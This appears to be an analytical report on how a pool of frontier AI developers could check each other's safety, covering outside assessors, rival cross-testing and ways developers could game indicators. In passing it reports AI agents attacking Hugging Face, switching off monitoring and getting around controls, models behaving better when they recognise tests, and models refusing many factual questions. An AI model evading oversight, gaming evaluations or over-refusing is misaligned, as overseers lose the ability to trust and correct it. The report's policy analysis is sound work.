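| What the assessor cannot publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results about internal-only models |
| What it can reveal about its limits | How redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

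Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

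The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters a good deal to a pool because a member can cause harm with a system it has not released, as happened when agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Transluce may learn something important about such a system and be able to tell only OpenAI.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, test the model at different points in training and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this review is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

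Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help fix problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A pool could reasonably count this work as part of OpenAI's own safety effort, but should not treat it as an independent check.

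OpenAI's new terms let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers will know when evidence is missing. This improves on the terms of a trial in the summer, in which the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

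The assessors will also have more time. If all six people from Apollo work full time, they will spend about 520 working days at OpenAI, compared with 180 to 250 for a full INPO review of a reactor. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

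The new arrangements mix levels on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. Transluce's time on site fits AAL-1, but the transcripts and safety documents it will read belong to AAL-2. Apollo has the months that AAL-2 calls for. An AAL-2 audit would also examine how OpenAI's managers decide whether to release a model, which neither pilot will do. OpenAI and Transluce plan to include information on how test results affect those decisions in their early 2027 follow-up. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a pool most needs to know about a member.

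### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dispute with OpenAI gives him a reason to be harsh, but the published terms support his main point.

Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. So an engineer without that approval cannot privately discuss concerns about a manager's decision with Apollo. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, can promise staff confidentiality.

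Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Internal messages would show a pool how people argue about a release date when a test result is ambiguous, which no policy document can show. But Brundage and colleagues call for such access only at AAL-3, so its absence from a first pilot is less surprising than the limits on interviews.

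Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what it lets assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the objection. Different terms would also prevent a pool from telling whether one member's clean report reflected better conduct or narrower access.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and get formal statements from the company about what they learn informally. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing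 its main safety claims.

OpenAI's refusals could be useful evidence. Suppose a developer with nothing to hide declines one in ten requests to confirm something an employee said, because it has honest reasons for secrecy, while a developer with a problem declines three in ten. Each refusal would then triple the odds that there is a problem. Apollo can report refusals, so a pool could count them even without knowing the reasons for them.

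### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

None of these assessors belongs to a rival developer. In the only known case of direct testing between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in early summer 2025. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

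Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were about as well aligned as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which limited their false answers.

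The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's products and publish criticism without a breakdown in relations. It also put each company's models through tests that its own staff had not written. But both companies had agreed to take part and knew the other was preparing a report, so each had a reason to be polite. Each company also knew its own models better and may have been less skilled at drawing out bad behaviour from the other's.

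The main limit for a pool is that the tests covered only the behaviour of released models, which amounts to AAL-1 at most. Neither company examined the other's staffing, security, training runs or decisions. A customer with a good set of tests and the same relaxed safeguards could have done something similar.

The Wired article *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

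### Why rivals seldom inspect each other

American reactor owners lend INPO hundreds of people a year to review each other's plants. When they founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a reviewer who took home a good idea did not take customers from the plant's owner. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world. An engineer who spent two weeks watching a rival train a model could learn which methods work and save their own employer months of failed experiments, and a confidentiality agreement could not make them forget what they had learned.

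Developers fear that even evaluators who do not work for a competitor could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters article published by CNA. Cooling-off periods reduce the risk, but they shrink an already small supply of experts.

Inspections also create security risks. Each person or laptop with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives thieves another way to steal it. Inspectors may also learn how a model helps with cyberattacks or how to get around its safeguards. If all five members of a pool inspected each other, four outside teams would have access to each company, compared with one team under a shared inspectorate.

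Competition law also complicates inspections by rivals. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The European Union has a similar ban. Checking a rival's safety procedures is not illegal in itself, but an inspector would probably learn when the rival planned to release its next model and how much computing power it had. A court might treat sharing this information as evidence of collusion. A rule that no member may release a model until the others are satisfied would be riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

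Lawyers usually handle this by putting an independent body between the competitors and restricting what each receives. US law also limits plaintiffs to their actual losses in cases against certain research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government. This limit might protect a pool when it writes safety standards, but it is less clear that it would cover inspections.

Technology can solve part of the secrecy problem. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which AVERI examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. Both sides approved the code, and the hardware proved that the approved code was running. Google then supplied the encrypted model weights, and AVERI supplied encrypted, previously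 unused questions. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

Google did not see the questions in advance, so it could not prepare for them, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Two rivals could test each other in the same way. But the method works for questions put to a finished model, and it would not help an inspector judge whether tired staff had skipped a check.

A shared assessor could compare companies without giving rivals access to one another. METR already works with OpenAI and is in talks with Anthropic, and Accenture plans to work for several developers. But under agreements like those OpenAI has signed, an assessor could not tell the other companies everything it learned at one of them. The members of a pool would have to instruct their assessors to share findings with the pool, as INPO's members did when they let their property insurer read their evaluation reports.

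### Who chooses and pays the checker

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations when the plants they audited had not hired them. AI companies currently mostly choose their own assessors.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce pays its staff, and OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |
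| White House accord | The company, judging by OpenAI's approach | Left open in OpenAI's approach, which includes an assessor that takes no payment |
| California's 2025 act | The company, if it uses one | No rule on payment |
| Compulsory commercial insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium |
| A mutual owned by developers | The mutual | All members, through their premiums |

The heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its commitments, although it chose the assessors and agreed the scope with them. If the government accepts that, a signatory can meet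 the accord's external auditor commitment with an assessor it chose.

California's 2025 act requires developers to describe any use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, but they choose the evaluators themselves. A state that made audits compulsory would still have to decide who hires the auditors, as Gujarat's experience shows.

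Under the compulsory insurance that Trout proposes, the insurer rather than the developer would choose the inspectors and what they examine, because it might have to pay a claim. A developer could still move to a more lenient insurer. If only a few insurers were willing to sell such cover, the developer would have little choice, but those insurers would also have few customers and might not want to lose one. A mutual insurer that every developer had to join would prevent shopping around, though its members would still jointly control the inspectors.

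Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that would help under any of these arrangements. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. A nonprofit would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at large American companies. Under that system, companies still pay their own auditors, but the board inspects those auditors.

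A pool could provide the shared funding that Anthropic says it wants. Assessments as long as Apollo's at each of five developers would take about 2,600 working days in total. At an illustrative rate of $2,000 a day, they would cost $5.2 million, or just over $1 million per member. Each member's share would be 2–3.5% of the $30–50 million a year that $500 million of catastrophe cover might cost at the prices insurers quoted to Trout.

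## How easily frontier AI developers could game each indicator

Assessments may be cheap, but once a member's premium depends on the results, it has a reason to look better than it is. Suppose a pool takes 20% off a $40 million premium for a good score, which saves the member $8 million a year. As with a skipped precaution, the member would weigh this reward *R* against the chance of exposure *q* and the penalty *F*, but a fake also has a cost of its own, *C*. Faking pays when

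*R > C + q × F*

With a $25 million penalty, a $100,000 fake is profitable unless the pool catches it about one year in three. If the fake costs $6 million, an 8% chance of exposure deters it. For each indicator, the pool therefore needs to know who produces it, what a fake would cost and what would expose one. It also has to distinguish evidence of cheating from an opportunity to cheat, because frontier AI developers have many opportunities and outsiders have proved very little cheating.

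### Safety spending and staffing

Developers produce their own figures for safety spending. The best-known figure is a promise that OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips.)

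OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

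OpenAI disputes that it broke the promise. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether the company would honour it, and requested the actual percentage only if it would not. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, which it described as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. It added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also reaffirmed the 20%, which The Decoder described as being for "safety measures".

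The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, since the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety research in general.

The size of the promise was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year, so it uses 1,500 units over four years. It could claim to have kept a 20% promise by spending any of these amounts:

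| Reading of the promise | Units for safety | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's supply, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first year's supply, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's supply | 300 | 20% |

The 1–2% figure therefore doesn't settle the question on its own, since a company that planned to use most of the compute in the fourth year could have started at that level. The refused requests are stronger evidence. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI turned down work that its own experts wanted to do while most of the promised compute was unused. This is the closest any case comes to documented gaming of an effort indicator at an AI developer, though it rests mainly on the accounts of anonymous sources, who said they feared losing their jobs or equity.

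A developer can also raise its reported safety spending by broadening what it counts as safety. OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its techniques for aligning AI. The same training also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful, so a company could honestly count much of the work on its main product as alignment. Work on bias, disinformation and addiction is also safety work and may be valuable, but it mostly doesn't reduce the risks a catastrophe pool would pay for. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

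Staff numbers are even easier to inflate. If 200 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, a company can report 20 full-time safety staff or 200 people who work on safety. Google and Meta have spread their safety staff across other teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The companies argue that safety work belongs throughout the company, while critics say a dedicated team is better at securing resources and a say in decisions. The companies may be right, but a dedicated team would be much easier for a pool to count. When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, it reassigned the remaining staff of about 25, so its total headcount could have stayed the same.

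A pool could check compute claims against the computing cluster's records, which show who ran each job and how many chips it used. An auditor could pick 100 jobs labelled "safety" at random and ask what question each one answered and who used the result. To fake its claims, a developer would need false explanations for thousands of jobs, which is harder than changing one number in a report. The auditor should also see refused requests for compute. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, however, auditors see accounts of computing use only at AAL-3.

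### Commitments that a developer can rewrite

On 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect without the earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies instead on published roadmaps and risk reports.

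This argument is reasonable for one company acting alone, but every other developer could use it too. A pool that included all the leading developers could weaken the argument by making any pause apply to everyone, although competition law makes such an agreement risky.

Anthropic changed its rule openly, but a developer that kept a pause pledge on its website while privately intending to ignore it would look better to a pool. If a pool fines members only for breaking promises, they will make vaguer ones.

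OpenAI has changed its commitments too. Fortune (2026) reported, based on the company's tax filing, that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Changing one word is easy, and it doesn't show whether the company's conduct changed.

A promise can also lose its force without any change in the text. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival that comes closer to safely building artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had made this clause his top safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to Tech Brew, his notes record that he found, as the deal closed, that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. Someone who read only the charter would not have known about the veto. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, so he has an interest in how people judge OpenAI.

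The California Attorney General makes a more serious accusation, that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, this would be false reporting. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated. A pool can't issue subpoenas, so its contract would need to give it a right to see members' records.

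Keeping dated copies of every framework would reveal any rewrite and take almost no effort. A pool could also require 90 days' notice of any change and apply the stricter of the old and new versions during that period. Checking whether a developer follows its framework takes more work. An assessor could choose three recent releases and look for evidence, dated before each release, that the developer completed every step it had promised. None of OpenAI's four current assessors has that task.

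### Test results

A developer usually decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish, so it can improve its scores without inventing any. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of requests, and the developer tests it with 100 requests. Chance alone moves the result by about three percentage points in either direction. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report about 6.5%.

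The reasoning settings used in a test also affect how informative its scores are. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI says it runs safety tests, such as those for banned content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. It tests for dangerous capabilities at the highest settings to find the limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, and OpenAI discloses them. But the safety scores give little information about how the model behaves when it reasons for longer, so a pool would want safety scores at both the lowest and highest settings.

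Older tests can also make a system look better than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. A developer that still used such tests could report good results for a system that now works for hours with access to software tools.

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capabilities and training compute. For example, a model can score higher on a test of factual accuracy by knowing more. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. To correct for this, a pool could predict each model's score from its general ability and give credit only for the difference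 between the actual and predicted scores. A model that scores 82 when similarly capable models average 80 would earn two points.

That study predates most of today's agents, and newer evidence, including OpenAI's November research on supervision, suggests that greater capability can also make safety harder to judge. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Evaluators also worry that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

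Limiting the time for outside testing is another easy way to get a clean result. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 states that independent evaluations often need at least 20. If a tester has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, four days give an 11% chance of finding it and 20 days give a 46% chance.

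The short deadline may have had more to do with the launch schedule than with any wish to hide flaws. Palisade Research's Dave Kasten told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The public knows about SecureBio's lost time because SecureBio published its testing conditions under AEF-1, so a pool could reasonably require the same disclosure from everyone who tests its members.

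A developer can also publish nothing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, the system card didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have run tests without publishing them, and that outsiders could not tell. According to the article, the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but the same silence about a more capable model would be much more worrying. A pool should treat a missing result as a bad one, because otherwise members will publish only the tests that went well.

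There is also evidence of developers accepting criticism of their tests. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that people could do with gpt-oss, models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained the models for dangerous tasks to see how capable they could become. It adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, published that number and gave METR reasons for rejecting the others. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent recommendations.

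One of these concerned a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. The error had made the models look more dangerous than they were, so mistakes in tests don't always favour the developer.

Test results can still be useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was strong evidence that current models that cheat on tasks are not doing so for a very long-term goal. A pool could make results harder to game by fixing the tests and settings in advance, requiring members to report every run, and keeping some questions secret. Rerunning a sample of the tests would cost much less than a second visit to a reactor, because the second team would usually need only access to the same model and some compute.

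### What assessors' reports could leave out

Outside assessors write their own reports, but the developer controls much of their evidence. OpenAI's agreements limit what each assessor studies, whom it can freely interview and what it can publish. These limits can lead to a favourable report without anyone lying.

An assessment with a narrow scope misses problems beyond it. Apollo's questions all concern whether models undermine their developers and whether anyone would notice, so Apollo could answer every one favourably at a company that had ignored its own release rules. A premium discount for "passing an outside assessment" would then reward the member for something the assessment never covered.

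OpenAI's choice of its largest reinforcement learning run for METR is more reassuring, since that is probably a harder test than a small run. But according to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Without this access, an assessor depends more on the developer's own records.

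A developer can hide a problem more easily by pre-approving interviewees. Suppose 100 people work on a model, ten of them have serious concerns, and an assessor interviews 20. If the assessor chooses the names at random, they have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If a manager chooses the names, that chance could be zero. OpenAI lets assessors ask for other interviewees, but an assessor rarely knows whom to ask for. A pool could avoid this by letting its assessors draw names from a full staff list.

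Redactions can hide how serious a finding is. For example, a report might state that a monitoring system missed some of 50 planted attacks but omit how many. Readers could not tell whether it missed two or 40, though the assessor could still warn them that the omission mattered.

Readers will take a published refusal as a sign of bad news, so a developer with good news has a reason to confirm it. But this works only for questions the assessor thinks to ask. The incentive is also weaker when the developer can blame trade secrets for any refusal or when the assessor hopes for another contract. In a post that thezvi quotes, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that none of his colleagues could explain why the auditors had to.

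Assessors have their own reasons to be polite to developers, who can benefit from this without bribing anyone. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products encourage a cordial relationship with those companies, and that some of its staff have close personal ties to the companies' employees.

Legal rewards could increase the pressure. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a new Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A failed California bill would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. Under such schemes, a lenient certificate could be worth far more than an $8 million discount. Like Trout, the article favours compulsory insurance instead.

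These terms would let OpenAI hide a good deal, but they aren't evidence that it has. METR and Redwood's summer review had more restrictive terms, and its public summary still reported flaws.

### Acts that are expensive to fake

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to the Wall Street Journal (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If a model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month delay costs $300 million. No company would give that up for an $8 million discount, so a pool can give the decision more weight than a policy document.

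Shelving a model suggests that a developer is careful about releases, but it also shows that the developer's training produced a model it could not rely on. A developer that never shelves a model may be more careful at an earlier stage, or it may not be looking for problems. Shelving also costs a company less if it has another good model to sell. If a pool paid members for shelving models, a member could announce a weak model it never meant to release and then cancel it.

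The same applies to a paused training run. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If chips that cost $10 billion a year to run stood idle for two weeks, a company would waste about $380 million. But it can use the chips for other work, so a pause may cost much less. Cluster records would show whether the chips were idle and whether the run had continued under another name.

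Developers have also published unfavourable findings about themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could get around technical controls if they lacked proper safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI also published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. It had some reason to be frank, because the victim already knew about the attack. Its October report that its agents could switch off monitoring is stronger evidence of candour if no outsider had already found the problem. California used that report in its lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that bad news they publish can be used against them, which would make future admissions more credible but probably less common.

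### Why gaming is harder to catch than in nuclear power

Research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies that use their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot observe them. AI also has four features that make gaming harder to detect.

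Practices at AI developers change quickly. INPO can compare a reactor with its own record from several years ago, but a fall in an AI developer's score may mean only that the test became harder. A member can also change its measure and claim, perhaps truthfully, that the old one was out of date.

A pool of five developers could hardly ever tell from its own data whether an indicator had stopped working because members were gaming it. Morrow and colleagues could check whether survey scores predicted safety because they had 63 nuclear sites, enough for a correlation of about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With five developers, the correlation would have to be about 0.88.

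The group would also find it hard to expel a member that cheated. If five members had each pledged $3 billion and one were expelled, the other four would each have to raise their pledge to $3.75 billion to keep the total at $15 billion.

**There is no agreed standard.** INPO evaluators use written criteria in 15 areas. AI evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include, though several organisations have adopted AEF-1. If all five developers skipped the same check, comparing them would not reveal the omission. Following common practice might not protect them in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one.

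Kierans and colleagues recommend detailed templates for documenting how companies trade off risks. They also point to aviation, where software makers must keep records that trace their work through the software's whole life. A pool could use such records to trace a test result back to the exact model and settings that produced it. But they expect good documentation to reduce a company's legal costs, which would give companies another reason to produce documents for appearance.

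**AI systems can affect their own safety measurements.** Models may recognise tests, and agents may interfere with monitoring. A developer's figures could therefore be false even if no employee faked them, and its managers would defend them sincerely, as BP's managers did with their injury rates.

AI also affects the people doing the checking. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

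The table gives the position for each indicator at the end of 2026.

| Indicator | Who produces it | Cost of a fake | What would expose it | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | The developer | Almost nothing, by relabelling other work | Cluster records and refused requests | Anonymous sources say OpenAI missed its 20% pledge; OpenAI disputes this |
| Safety staff | The developer | Almost nothing, by counting part-time contributors | Interviews with randomly chosen staff about their recent work | No proven case |
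| Published commitments | The developer | Nothing to rewrite, and little to ignore until someone checks | Dated copies and records of release decisions | Anthropic rewrote its policy openly; California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies |
| Test results | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Low, by choosing the tests, settings and time allowed | Secret questions, repeat tests and settings fixed in advance | Outside testers got too little time, but nobody has shown intent to mislead |
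| Assessors' reports | The assessor, using evidence the developer provides | Low, through a narrow scope or chosen interviewees | Random interviews and published refusals | Opportunity only |
| Incident counts | The developer | Low, by looking less carefully or reporting less | Victims, outside researchers and subpoenas | OpenAI's public count was too low, for unknown reasons |
| Culture surveys | Staff, through a survey the developer runs | Low, by choosing a good moment | Confidential interviews and complaints to outside bodies | No shared survey to game |
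| Shelved models and paused training | The developer | High, unless the model had little value or the chips had other work | Sales plans and cluster records | No proven case |
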